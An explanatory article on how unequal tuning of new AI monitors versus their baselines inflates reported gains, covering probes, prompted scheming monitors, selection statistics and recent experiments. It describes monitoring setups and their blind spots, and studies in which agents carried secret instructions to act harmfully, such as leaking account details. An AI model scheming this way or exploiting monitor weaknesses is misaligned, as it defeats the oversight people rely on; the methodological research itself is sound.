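# Unequal tuning effort between new monitors and their baselines

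## What a monitor, a baseline and tuning are

A monitor is a system that watches an AI model's inputs, outputs or internal activity and flags unwanted behaviour, such as a coding agent slipping a backdoor into a program or a user asking for help with a cyberattack. Papers that propose a new monitor usually support it by showing that it scored higher than an existing method, the baseline, on the same data. This comparison can mislead if the researchers searched hard for good settings for their own monitor but ran the baseline without adjusting it.

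In an invented example, a team builds a monitor that reads a language model's internal activations. They try 50 versions and keep the best, which scores 0.93 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For the baseline, they ask another language model to judge the same transcripts, using the first prompt they wrote, and it scores 0.90. Their paper reports a gain of 0.03. If they had tried 50 prompts, the baseline might have reached 0.91 or 0.94, and a reader of the paper can't tell which.

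### Monitors and baselines

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a monitor as any trusted system that flags specific behaviours in another model, usually a more powerful one. In practice, most monitors give each transcript a score, and the operator picks a threshold and flags any transcript that scores above it.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that the model computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, which has a single list of weights, w. It multiplies w with each token's activation x and averages over all n tokens, so the score is (w·x₁ + … + w·xₙ)/n. Training finds the weights that best separate transcripts labelled bad from those labelled harmless. The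 monitored model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation.

A prompted monitor is a language model given written instructions to judge a transcript and return a score or verdict. In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a monitor as a model paired with a prompt, so changing either one produces a different monitor. Their monitor reads an agent's tool calls and outputs, writes out some reasoning, and then gives a suspicion score from 1 to 10.

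The two kinds can be combined. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) ask the model whether a passage contains something such as violence, then train a probe on the activations that the question produces.

A baseline is the existing or simpler method that the new monitor has to beat. It may be a prompted monitor, an older probe, or something trivial such as flagging the longest transcripts. Flagging by length will do well on any dataset where the bad transcripts tend to be longer. Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for length and message count when they assembled their training data, which keeps a monitor from learning to rely on either.

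### Configurations, trials and data

A configuration is one full set of choices for a monitor, such as a particular layer, learning rate and random seed, or a particular model and prompt. A trial is one configuration tried and scored. Tuning means running trials and keeping a configuration that did well. The tuning budget is the amount of resources researchers use for tuning, measured in trials, computing time, labelled data or their own working hours.

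These units don't convert neatly into one another. In *Performance of Neural Operator Baselines on 'The Well' Dataset*, Pincha, Dimnaku and colleagues (2026) trained models that predict physical simulations. They allowed every run the same 12 hours on one graphics processor, but the runs they selected made between 4 and 596 passes over the training data, depending on the task.

Careful researchers split their data into three sets. They fit a probe on the training set, choose among configurations on the validation set, and use the test set once, to report how well the chosen configuration performs. The split matters because a configuration picked for its high score on some data probably owes part of that score to chance. Kramár and colleagues put no prompt in more than one set, and drew their test data from different sources than their validation data, so that a threshold chosen on one kind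 of traffic had to work on another.

### How papers score a monitor

At a given threshold, a monitor's recall is the share of bad transcripts it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless ones it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate, summarizes a monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that the monitor scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

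Much of that curve is useless in practice. If an operator screens 100,000 transcripts a day and ten of them are bad, a false-positive rate of 20% means about 20,000 false alarms, and even 1% means about 1,000. Many papers therefore report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, meaning the share of bad transcripts the monitor catches when the threshold is set so that, for example, 1% of harmless ones trigger it.

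Partial AUROC is a compromise between the two measures. It measures the area under the curve only at low false-positive rates and rescales it so that 1 is perfect. The score for guessing depends on the rescaling. Storf and colleagues use false-positive rates from 0 to 0.20 and divide the area by 0.20, which puts guessing at 0.1. The software package *pROC* offers another formula, under which guessing always scores 0.5. A monitor with an area of 0.11 in that range would score 0.55 with the first method and 0.75 with the second, so partial AUROCs from different papers may not be comparable.

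The choice of measure also affects tuning, because the best configuration on one measure may not be the best on another. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), optimising an activation monitor for low false-positive rates cut its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised its recall at a 10% false-positive limit from 0.778 to 0.811. That result was exploratory, and a variant for a 5% limit failed, with recall dropping from 0.719 to 0.574. Still, a baseline tuned for AUROC is at a disadvantage when it is judged on recall at 1% false positives.

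### What there is to tune

| Monitor | Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Layer | Early, middle or late; one layer or several |
| Probe | Pooling over tokens | Average, maximum, last token only, or a learned weighting |
| Probe | Regularisation | How strongly training penalises large weights |
| Probe | Learning rate | How big a step each training update takes |
| Probe | Seed | The random starting point for training |
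| Probe | Training data | Which examples, how many, in what mix |
| Prompted monitor | Model | Small and cheap, or large and expensive |
| Prompted monitor | Wording | Definitions, warnings, order of instructions |
| Prompted monitor | Examples | None, or several worked cases in the prompt |
| Prompted monitor | Score scale | Yes or no, 1 to 10, 0 to 100 |
| Prompted monitor | Reasoning effort | How much the model may think before it answers |
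| Prompted monitor | Threshold | The score above which it flags |
| Text length | Transformation | Count of tokens or messages; raw length or distance from the typical length |
| Text length | Cut-off | The length above which it flags |

The combinations multiply fast. Six choices with four options each already make 4,096 configurations, and nobody tries them all.

Good values also fail to carry over between closely related methods. Tillman and Mossing compared probes on raw activations with probes on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of mostly inactive features. The best value of their regularisation setting was 0.001 for the raw probe and 0.1 for the autoencoder probe, so reusing one probe's best value for the other would have been off by a factor of 100.

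Kramár and colleagues trained each of their probes from 100 seeds and kept the one with the lowest validation loss, so each seed was a tuning trial.

The score scale of a prompted monitor is easy to overlook. Storf and colleagues found that asking for a score from 1 to 10 worked significantly better at low false-positive rates than asking for a yes or no. A baseline prompt that ends in "answer yes or no" can therefore lose largely because of its answer format, not because the model understood the transcript less well. Their basic search covered 15 prompts on each of 3 models, 45 configurations in all, before they rewrote any prompts by hand or with software.

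Some tuning choices apply to both the new monitor and its baseline. Every score-based monitor, including a probe, needs a threshold, although AUROC does not depend on it. Probes can also have wording to tune. Hollinsworth and colleagues asked the agent a follow-up question after each tool call and read the activations from its answer. They tested three wordings of the question and used different ones for their two collections of agent tasks.

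Even a baseline that scores transcripts by their length can be tuned. Taking the logarithm of the length doesn't affect the AUROC, because the transcripts stay in the same order. Using the distance from a typical length instead changes the order, and could make the baseline work on data where both very short and very long transcripts are suspect.

### The failure itself

A paper may claim that a new monitoring method beats a baseline after comparing one configuration of each, with the new monitor's configuration chosen from a larger search. The reported gain then combines any real difference between the methods with the baseline's under-tuning gap, which is how far the baseline as run falls short of the same baseline when well tuned. Even if every number in the paper is correct, it would be a mistake to attribute the whole gain to the difference between the methods.

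Unequal tuning can happen by accident when researchers copy a baseline result from an older paper. Pincha and colleagues describe a large benchmark of physics simulations whose creators published baseline results and said openly that these were low-effort examples with little or no tuning. Later work treated the same figures as results from fully tuned baselines. Pincha and colleagues conclude that beating those figures is not, by itself, evidence of a better architecture.

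An untuned baseline can be the right one for a claim about out-of-the-box use, since many people will run a prompted monitor without tuning it and may want to know how well it performs that way. Hand (2006), in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress*, makes the related point that an expert who can fine-tune a classifier and a novice who has downloaded some software from the web would probably rank the same methods differently. But in a comparison of out-of-the-box use, the new monitor must also be run with default settings and a single seed.

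### Problems that look similar

Choosing a weak kind of baseline is a separate fault from tuning a baseline too little. A team could beat a perfectly tuned keyword filter and learn little, because nobody doubted that a keyword filter could be beaten. Boulesteix (2015), in *Ten Simple Rules for Reducing Overoptimistic Reporting in Methodological Computational Research*, warns against both comparing with methods no longer in use and comparing with good methods in bad settings. The choice of baseline can change the reported improvement a lot. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a study of automated tuning for the software that serves language models, one optimised routine ran 10.6 times as fast as the naive starting file but 2.03 times as fast as the version the search had improved on, which is the better reference point.

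Leaking test data means choosing a configuration on the same data that later provides the reported score. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) measured the effect in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They drew 30 random configurations at a time, trained a model with each, and picked the best one twice, once by validation accuracy and once by test accuracy. Across 36,000 trained models on image and language tasks, picking on the test set gave a real but usually small advantage. For 20 of the 24 pairings of model and task in their main analysis, the advantage was smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Rankings barely changed when they tuned all the models on the same data, but a model tuned on the test set did gain when its rival was tuned only on the validation set.

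So leakage that both sides share may leave a ranking more or less intact, at least with 30 trials per model and on tasks like these. But unequal tuning remains a problem even when the test data is kept completely separate. The invented team could have chosen among its 50 probes on a validation set and used the test set only once. The 0.93 would then be an unbiased estimate of how well that probe works, and the 0.90 an unbiased estimate for that first prompt, but the comparison between probes and prompting would be as unfair as before.

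Readers also confuse running cost with tuning. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model doing the same job. At that price, an operator might sensibly prefer a probe that catches slightly less, and a paper can make that case with both monitors well tuned. But running cost does affect how much tuning each monitor gets. Once a team has stored the activations, testing another probe may take seconds, while testing another prompt means running a language model on the whole validation set again. This difference encourages teams to try, say, fifty probes but only one prompt.

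### Why honest researchers do it

In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) complained that papers credit new architectures with gains that come from tuning. They cited a re-run in which a standard language model design, hardly changed since 1997, performed best once the designs were compared on equal terms. They also cited a 2009 critique of search-engine research, which found that papers had repeatedly beaten the same weak baselines without their improvements accumulating.

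Such complaints recur because ordinary research practice produces the problem. People get the best results from the methods they know. Hand observes that an expert in neural networks may well get better results with them than with a rival technique, and that inventors testing their own methods are the extreme case. He also repeats the statistician Bradley Efron's remark that it is hard to put the same effort into applying different methods.

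Debugging adds to the imbalance. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) describes how researchers tend to accept a poor result caused by an implementation problem when it comes from a competing method, but look for the bug when it comes from their own. The same habit would affect monitors. Researchers would see a score of 0.70 from a prompted monitor as a limitation of prompting, but would suspect a mistake in the code if their new probe scored 0.70.

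When a team stops tuning also affects the comparison. A team whose monitor does worse than the baseline keeps working on it, then starts writing the paper once the monitor does better. The team has no similar reason to keep improving the baseline, because that takes time and money and can only shrink or erase the monitor's reported advantage. Publication also favours results in which the new method wins. Of the 43 papers proposing new methods that Boulesteix and colleagues examined, none reported that its method did worse than existing ones. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that authors may optimise both their method and the design of the study in its favour without being aware of it.

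In *Essential guidelines for computational method benchmarking*, Weber and colleagues (2019) advise anyone running a neutral comparison to be about equally familiar with all the methods in it, or to involve the people who made them. A team that has just spent months inventing one of the two monitors cannot be equally familiar with both, however honest it is.

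## The arithmetic of unequal search

The advantage a team gets from extra tuning depends on how many configurations it tries and how much those configurations differ in quality. Under simple assumptions, a short calculation gives its size, even for two equally good monitors.

### The best of k trials

Suppose a team draws configurations of its monitor at random, and their true scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean m and standard deviation s. A configuration's true score is the one it would get on unlimited data. Each true score equals m + s·Z, where Z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the team could see true scores, it would keep the configuration with the largest Z, and after k trials its expected score would be

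m + s·E(k)

where E(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws. With one trial there is nothing to choose between, so E(1) is 0. E(10) is about 1.54 and E(50) is about 2.25.

Suppose the configurations of two monitors, A and B, have the same mean AUROC of 0.80 and the same standard deviation of 0.03, so that neither monitor is better. A team that tries 50 configurations of A and one of B can expect best scores of about 0.867 and 0.80, and would report a gain of about 0.067. If it tries 10 configurations of B, the expected gap falls to about 0.021. The nine extra trials remove more than two thirds of the gap because E(k) rises quickly at first and then slowly. Going from 50 trials to 200 would add only 0.015 to A's score.

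All 51 configurations come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the best. Since 50 of them belong to A, A wins 50 times out of 51, or 98% of the time. If B gets 10 trials, A wins 50 times out of 60, or 83% of the time. These probabilities are the same for any value of s, and they don't require a normal distribution.

### Noise in the validation score

In practice the team sees only validation scores, which differ from true scores partly by luck because the validation set is finite. Suppose each validation score equals the true score plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation t. Validation scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + t²), which is larger than the true scores' s, and the highest of k has an expected value of m + √(s² + t²)·E(k).

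Some of that height above the mean is real and some is luck. With normal scores and normal errors, the expected real share is s²/(s² + t²). Multiplying the height by this share, and by what remains, splits it into two parts:

- the real gain from choosing, s²/√(s² + t²)·E(k)
- the selection optimism, t²/√(s² + t²)·E(k)

If t is 0.02 in the example above, 69% of the height reflects a real gain. After 50 trials, the chosen configuration has an expected validation score of 0.881 and an expected true score of 0.856. The real gain is about 0.056, and the validation score overstates the true score by about 0.025.

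| Trials | E(k) | True score of the choice, no noise | Validation score of the choice, t = 0.02 | True score of the choice, t = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.835 | 0.842 | 0.829 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.846 | 0.855 | 0.838 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.856 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 0.882 | 0.899 | 0.869 |

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version that scores best. They note that the real part is the breeder's equation from genetics, which predicts how much of the selected parents' advantage will appear in their offspring. They also warn against approximating E(k) as √(2 ln k), a common shortcut that gives 1.67 for four trials instead of the correct 1.03.

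Their experiments show how large the optimism can be with small validation sets. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the researchers also scored candidates on 600 held-out items. When the winner was chosen on 16 items, its real advantage over the average candidate in its round was 1% to 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. In a pre-registered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on the 16 items used to choose them than on held-out data. With 256 items, the difference was 1 to 5 points.

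Scoring the chosen configuration on a fresh test set removes the optimism. In the example, A's expected test score is 0.856. But B, run once, still has an expected test score of 0.80, so the paper still reports a gain of 0.056 between two equally good monitors. This remainder is B's under-tuning gap, the improvement that the same 50 trials would have given it. (A normal distribution has no upper limit, so "well tuned" has to mean tuned with some stated number of trials.)

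Collecting more data doesn't close the gap. A larger test set narrows the confidence interval around 0.056, which makes the difference look more certain. A larger validation set reduces t, so the team chooses better among A's configurations, and the gap grows towards 0.067.

### Where real searches depart from the model

The value of 0.03 for s is invented, and only experiments can show how widely the configurations of real monitors vary. The model also relies on several assumptions that do not hold in real searches.

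One assumption is that validation errors are independent. A team normally scores all its configurations on the same validation set. If that set happens to be easy, every score rises and the choice stays the same. Only errors that differ between configurations belong in t. Hu and Tang include a shared error in their version of the model, and in their runs the unshared part made up 44 to 60% of the noise variance.

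The true scores may not be independent either. Fifty light rewordings of the same prompt will have similar true scores. If the correlation between any two of them is 0.5, the expected gain from choosing is multiplied by √(1 − 0.5), which reduces it from 0.067 to about 0.048. But people rarely tune by drawing at random. They try more of what worked, which can raise the average quality of later trials and produce a larger gain than the formula predicts.

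The assumption that scores are normally distributed is the easiest to drop. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (Lourie, Cho and He, 2023) uses a rule that holds for any distribution, as long as the trials are independent: if F(y) is the chance that one trial scores at most y, the chance that the best of k trials scores at most y is F(y)^k. The best score therefore depends on the upper end of the distribution. Hu and Tang found that occasional disastrous rewrites stretched the lower end. Such failures increase s without making the best configurations better, so a formula based on s will overstate the gain from searching.

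AUROC can't exceed 1, and most monitors will level off well below that. *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima* (Lourie, He and Cho, 2025) argues that, close to the best settings, performance falls off like a quadratic curve, plus normally distributed noise from the random seed. Without the seed noise, the expected shortfall from the best attainable score shrinks in proportion to k^(−2/γ), where k is the number of trials and γ is the number of settings that effectively matter. Ten times as many trials would then cut the shortfall to a tenth with two such settings, but only to about a third with four.

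They tested the theory by training 1,024 configurations each of a small language model, a text classifier and an image classifier. For all three, the predicted pattern held over between a third and a half of the search space. If monitors behave the same way, the difference between 50 trials and 10 may be negligible for a monitor with only one or two important settings, though the difference between 50 trials and one could still be large.

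### Curves of expected performance

The calculations so far assumed two monitors with the same mean and spread. Real methods differ in both, so which method is better may depend on the amount of tuning. In *Show Your Work*, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a curve of the expected best validation score against the number of trials. Researchers can estimate this curve from trials they have already run.

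Suppose a team has recorded N trials and sorted the scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. The estimated best score after n trials is the sum, over all j from 1 to N, of

v_j · [(j/N)ⁿ − ((j−1)/N)ⁿ]

The term in square brackets is the chance that v_j is the highest of n scores drawn from the record with replacement.

For example, suppose five prompts for a prompted monitor scored 0.82, 0.83, 0.84, 0.85 and 0.86, and five versions of a probe scored 0.70, 0.75, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90. If two of the five scores are drawn at random with replacement, the chances that the best score drawn is the lowest, second-lowest and so on up to the highest of the five are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25. Weighting the probe's scores by these chances gives an expected best score of 0.84.

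| Trials for each monitor | Prompted monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.800 |
| 2 | 0.848 | 0.840 |
| 3 | 0.852 | 0.860 |
| 4 | 0.854 | 0.872 |
| 5 | 0.856 | 0.879 |

The prompted monitor leads when each method gets one or two trials, and the probe leads when each gets three or more. Unequal budgets can exaggerate either lead. The probe leads by 0.023 when both methods get five trials, but by 0.039 when it gets five and only one prompt is tried. With five prompts and one version of the probe, the prompted monitor leads by 0.056.

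Dodge and colleagues found a crossing like this in real data. They ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple classifier) and a convolutional neural network on sorting film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy for budgets below about 10 trials and the neural network did better with more, so two honest teams with different budgets could have published opposite conclusions.

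The estimator assumes that the trials are independent random draws, so it doesn't apply when someone adjusts settings by hand after each result. It also can't predict the results of running more trials than were recorded.

The estimates have a further problem when few trials are recorded. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that they are too low on average, because drawing with replacement can pick the same trial twice. Their alternative averages the best score over every possible set of n different trials. In the example, this puts both monitors at exactly 0.85 after two trials, so even the point where the curves cross depends on the formula. They also showed a case with 25 recorded trials in which the original estimator, on average, ranked the worse of two text classifiers above the better one.

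Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, replied that the unbiased formula's estimates vary more from sample to sample. When they compared two models using 15 to 30 trials each, the unbiased formula led to the wrong choice more often than the biased formula. Neither formula can make up for a lack of trials. Lourie and colleagues (2023) drew two different samples of 25 trials from the data behind Tang's example and got contradictory answers about whether one classifier ever overtakes the other. They developed confidence bands that show this uncertainty. When they compared the language model DeBERTaV3 with its predecessor, 48 trials of each were enough to separate the two at every budget.

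### The choice of search space

Even if both methods get the same number of trials, someone still has to choose which settings to search and over what range. In the model above, the search space determines m and s. Fifty prompts that differ only in punctuation might have an s of 0.005, and trying them all would add about 0.011 AUROC. Trying fifty varied probes with an s of 0.03 would add 0.067.

Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, showed how the choice of search space can change a conclusion. Their example compares optimisers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. They first repeated a well-known image classification experiment that searched over learning rates but left the other settings of one optimiser, Adam, at their defaults. Adam did worse than simpler optimisers such as stochastic gradient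 descent (SGD). They then also tuned ε, a constant in Adam's update formula that people usually leave alone, and all the optimisers performed about equally well. Confidence intervals did not reveal the problem, because they measure variation within a search space, not the effect of choosing that space.

Cooper and colleagues turn the example into a formal argument by imagining a demon who wants to mislead a researcher. The demon has a limited amount of computing time, t. It can choose search ranges and random seeds, run searches, and delete results before the researcher sees them. Let p be the claim that one method beats another. The researcher's way of drawing conclusions is deceptive if the demon could get them to conclude p within time t, and could also get them to conclude not-p. In symbols, a safe procedure satisfies

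¬(◇ₜBp ∧ ◇ₜB¬p)

where B means "the researcher concludes that" and ◇ₜ means "the demon can bring it about, in expected time t, that". No real demon is needed. It represents the worst that could come of choices that honest researchers make arbitrarily.

A sufficiently sceptical researcher can always satisfy this condition by concluding p only if the results support p and no search within time t could have supported not-p. Suppose the demon could get this researcher to conclude p, and could also get them to conclude not-p. Then no search within time t would support not-p, yet some search within time t would, which is a contradiction.

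Nobody can check every possible search, so Cooper and colleagues also give a version for random search. The researcher runs K·R trials, divides them into R groups of K, and concludes p only if every group supports it. The safety guarantee requires a limit, γ, on how much the permitted search distributions can differ, and an R of at least √(t·exp(γK)/K). Because of the exponential, the number of trials becomes impractically large unless the permitted search distributions are very similar. The guarantee covers only consistency, so a safe procedure can still reach a false conclusion.

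They tried a looser version on the optimisers, running 200 random trials for each. They repeatedly drew small samples of the results and recorded which conclusion the majority in each sample supported. About 79% of the samples contradicted the claim that SGD beats Adam. A researcher who required 75% agreement would reject the claim, but one who required 80% would draw no conclusion.

Equal trial counts can hide a one-sided search when comparing monitors. A team could try 50 probes spread across every layer of a model and 50 prompts that all ask for a yes-or-no answer, then truthfully report 50 trials for each method.

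### Two studies from 2026

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studies the winner's curse, the tendency of a winning score to be too high, in comparisons of tuned and default prompts. The 176 comparisons cover 11 open-weight language models, mathematics and law questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, two tuning methods and four tuning budgets. Common practice is to score every candidate on a set of questions and report the winner's score on those same questions. The paper's correction freezes the shortlist of candidates, then splits a separate pool of questions in half ten times, each time using one half to weight the candidates and the other to score them.

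The common practice overstated the tuned score by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 points relative to the chosen reference value, depending on the subject and tuning method. It correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default in 109 of the 176 comparisons, and the correction did so in 167.

But these figures overstate the problem. The reference is the expected score of a candidate picked at random from the shortlist, with slightly better odds for higher scorers. A candidate that scores 5 points higher gets only about 5% more weight, so the reference is close to the shortlist's average. The best candidate may really be better than that average. Zhang and colleagues used fresh data to check each method against the quantity it was meant to estimate. The common practice was off by 0.22 points on average and the correction by 0.24. Both got the direction right in 165 of 176 comparisons, so selection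 optimism was probably small on these tasks.

Their simulation of unequal search compared two systems whose candidates all had the same true accuracy, about 60%, and scored them on the same 500 questions. One system had 3 candidates and the other had between 3 and 50. Reporting the best score inflated the result by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50. The system with 50 candidates beat the one with 3 in 94% of runs, which matches the 50 in 53 chance that the top scorer among 53 equally accurate candidates comes from the larger system. When each system had its own set of questions, the one with more candidates won 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the number of candidates.

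No candidate in this simulation was better than any other, so s was zero and the whole apparent gain was selection optimism, which a fresh test set would have removed. The simulation therefore shows only half of the problem and can't show under-tuning, which arises only when some configurations really are better than others.

Model rankings hardly changed in the experiments on test-set tuning by Fregonara and colleagues, which might seem to suggest that tuning faults matter little. If the validation and test sets are equally noisy, the measured advantage of choosing on the test set should equal the selection optimism in the model above. This advantage was 0.1 to 0.2 points on the image benchmark CIFAR-10, 0.7 to 1.6 on the small benchmark MNIST-1D, and 1.0 to 1.6 on MRPC, a test of recognising paraphrases. The differences were small partly because choosing on the validation set and choosing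 on the test set often picked the same configuration, in 48% of runs on CIFAR-10 and 41% on MNIST-1D.

The rankings stayed the same because tuning on the test set raised every model's score by a similar amount. Tuning only one model this way could have changed them. On MNIST-1D, the third-ranked network scored 63.58% when tuned on the validation set and 64.75% when tuned on the test set. The top network scored 64.59% with validation tuning, so tuning only the third-ranked network on the test set would have put it first. The same would happen on MRPC, where test-set tuning raises the second-ranked model from 85.96% to 87.13%, above the leader's 86.23%.

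Every model also got 30 trials, so the amount of search was equal. A baseline run only once would have missed the real gains from the other 29 trials.

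## Experiments on how much tuning improves a monitor

The more a baseline's performance varies between configurations, the more a single run can understate it. Several recent experiments measured this variation in real monitors by changing only the configuration and keeping the task and data the same.

### Searching for a better prompt

Storf and colleagues ran the most useful of these experiments, on prompted monitors for scheming, which they define broadly as an AI model deceiving people while it pursues misaligned goals. They chose among prompts using two sets of 1,000 synthetic transcripts. For the first set, STRIDE, a language model wrote each transcript in a single pass and then revised it to look more realistic. For the second, Gloom, one model played the agent and another played the computer it was working on.

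They tested the chosen monitors on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software sandboxes. Half came from agents with secret instructions to do something harmful, such as leaking account details, and automatic checks confirmed that those agents had succeeded.

The researchers started with a one-sentence prompt asking for a suspicion score. They then searched over 15 prompts on three models. Six frontier models wrote 12 of the prompts, and the researchers wrote the other three.

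| Prompted monitor | Partial AUROC on the test transcripts |
|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt | 0.735 |
| Best of the search on Gloom | 0.853 |
| Best of the search on STRIDE | 0.866 |
| One-sentence prompt after human refinement on Gloom | 0.895 |

Human refinement took up to three rounds. In each round, the researchers grouped the monitor's mistakes by theme and looked at how other monitors had judged the same transcripts correctly. They then wrote five versions of the prompt that added the missing idea with varying emphasis, and kept the version that scored best on validation data. They also tried two automatic optimisers, GEPA and MIPROv2. GEPA has a language model diagnose failures and rewrite the prompt, while MIPROv2 searches over combinations of instructions and worked examples.

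Refinement helped when it started from the one-sentence prompt. When it started from the best prompt found by the search, it usually left the test score about the same or lowered it. The one exception was human refinement on STRIDE, which did significantly better than the best prompt from the search. Storf and colleagues treat that result as isolated and conclude that performance had largely levelled off after the search. They suspect that further optimisation fitted quirks of the synthetic transcripts. They also noticed that an instruction added to fix one kind of mistake tended to change how suspiciously the monitor rated transcripts in general, which caused new mistakes. The automatic optimisers were at a disadvantage because they had a light budget and minimised classification errors at a fixed cut-off instead of maximising partial AUROC.

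Suppose a new probe scored 0.86 on the same transcripts. It would beat the one-sentence prompt by 0.125 but roughly tie with the prompts from the search. If 0.895 counts as well tuned, the one-sentence prompt has an under-tuning gap of 0.16, and the search closes 74% to 82% of it. The true share may be higher, because 0.895 was the best test score in the study and is probably partly due to luck.

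A smaller pilot with the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 followed the same pattern. Trying the 15 prompts raised partial AUROC by 0.19 over the untuned prompt. Human refinement, GEPA and fine-tuning (training the model itself on the labelled transcripts) all finished with confidence intervals that overlapped the result of the prompt search. The gain from the search was very uneven across the five test environments:

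| Test environment | Untuned prompt | Best of 15 prompts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud configuration | 0.922 | 0.937 | 0.015 |
| Command-line tasks | 0.977 | 0.993 | 0.016 |
| Digital assistant | 0.731 | 0.990 | 0.259 |
| Office workflows | 0.479 | 0.784 | 0.305 |
| Model evaluation code | 0.433 | 0.749 | 0.316 |

A paper that tested only on command-line tasks could leave its prompted baseline untuned without distorting the comparison much. On the evaluation code, an untuned baseline would inflate a competing monitor's gain by about 0.3.

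Fine-tuning required tuning the learning rate. The researchers tried five, and at the highest the model soon gave 87% of the validation transcripts a score of either 1 or 10, the only two scores in its training data. With so many transcripts tied, the scores lost the ranking that partial AUROC measures. A team that picked this learning rate for a fine-tuned baseline and trained for too long would have concluded that fine-tuning works badly.

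An untuned prompt sometimes makes a baseline look much worse than it is, but one study of one task can't establish that the gap is usually this large or that 15 prompts would be enough elsewhere. The one-sentence prompt was deliberately crude, and most researchers would probably write a longer one for a baseline. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the monitor, the prompt that ranked highest on Gloom did slightly worse on the test transcripts than the median prompt, although the error bars overlapped. On STRIDE, test scores did rise with rank. Much of the improvement may therefore come from using any reasonably detailed prompt, and less from choosing the best of them.

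The scheming was also artificial, and the test set left out the roughly 49% of runs in which an agent received a secret task but didn't complete it. The levelling-off is probably not just a result of using synthetic data, though, because a search and one round of refinement on 1,000 transcripts from the test environments produced a monitor that scored 0.81, no better than the others.

### Catching more by flagging more

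A new prompt can make a monitor catch more bad behaviour simply by making it flag more of everything. *Signal detection theory* separates this effect from real improvement. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applies the theory to language models that accept or reject recommendations. In this setting, sensitivity is how well the model distinguishes flawed recommendations from sound ones, and the criterion is how much evidence of a problem it needs before it rejects one.

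If a monitor returns scores, an operator can move the threshold to change the criterion without changing the sensitivity. A monitor that answers yes or no has no threshold, and its criterion depends on the wording of the prompt. Rewording the prompt may change the criterion, the sensitivity or both.

A test in *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard the two are to tell apart. The benchmark has 1,505 pairs of responses, each with one bad and one harmless response, and the monitor gives a yes-or-no verdict on each. The test compared a plain prompt with a few-shot prompt, which puts several labelled examples before the case to be judged.

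The last column below is a calculation from their published rates. It assumes that each verdict comes from a hidden suspicion score, and that the scores of bad and harmless cases follow bell curves of equal width. The distance between the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

d′ = z(recall) − z(false-positive rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ turns a position back into a proportion.

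| Model | Misses, plain → few-shot | False alarms, plain → few-shot | Implied AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36% → 18% | 32% → 48% | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 15% → 11% | 36% → 46% | 0.84 → 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17% → 22% | 41% → 35% | 0.80 → 0.79 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30% → 30% | 39% → 29% | 0.72 → 0.78 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that better prompting mainly moves the operating point. Three of the four models fit this conclusion: GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash missed less misbehaviour but raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek-V3 did the reverse. Qwen3-14B improved, because its false alarms fell by ten points and it missed no more than before. A different prompt, which asked for quoted evidence of misbehaviour, cut Qwen3-14B's misses to 20% and its false alarms to 36%.

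When monitors are compared at a single operating point, one that merely flags more readily can easily look better at detection. The few-shot prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's recall from 64% to 82%, which would look like an 18-point gain in a paper that reported only recall. But if the plain prompt had produced a score, and the operator had lowered the threshold until 48% of harmless cases triggered it, its recall would have been about 78% by the bell-curve calculation. Only about 4 of the 18 points would then reflect better detection. The calculation is rough because it pools three kinds of misbehaviour that differ in difficulty.

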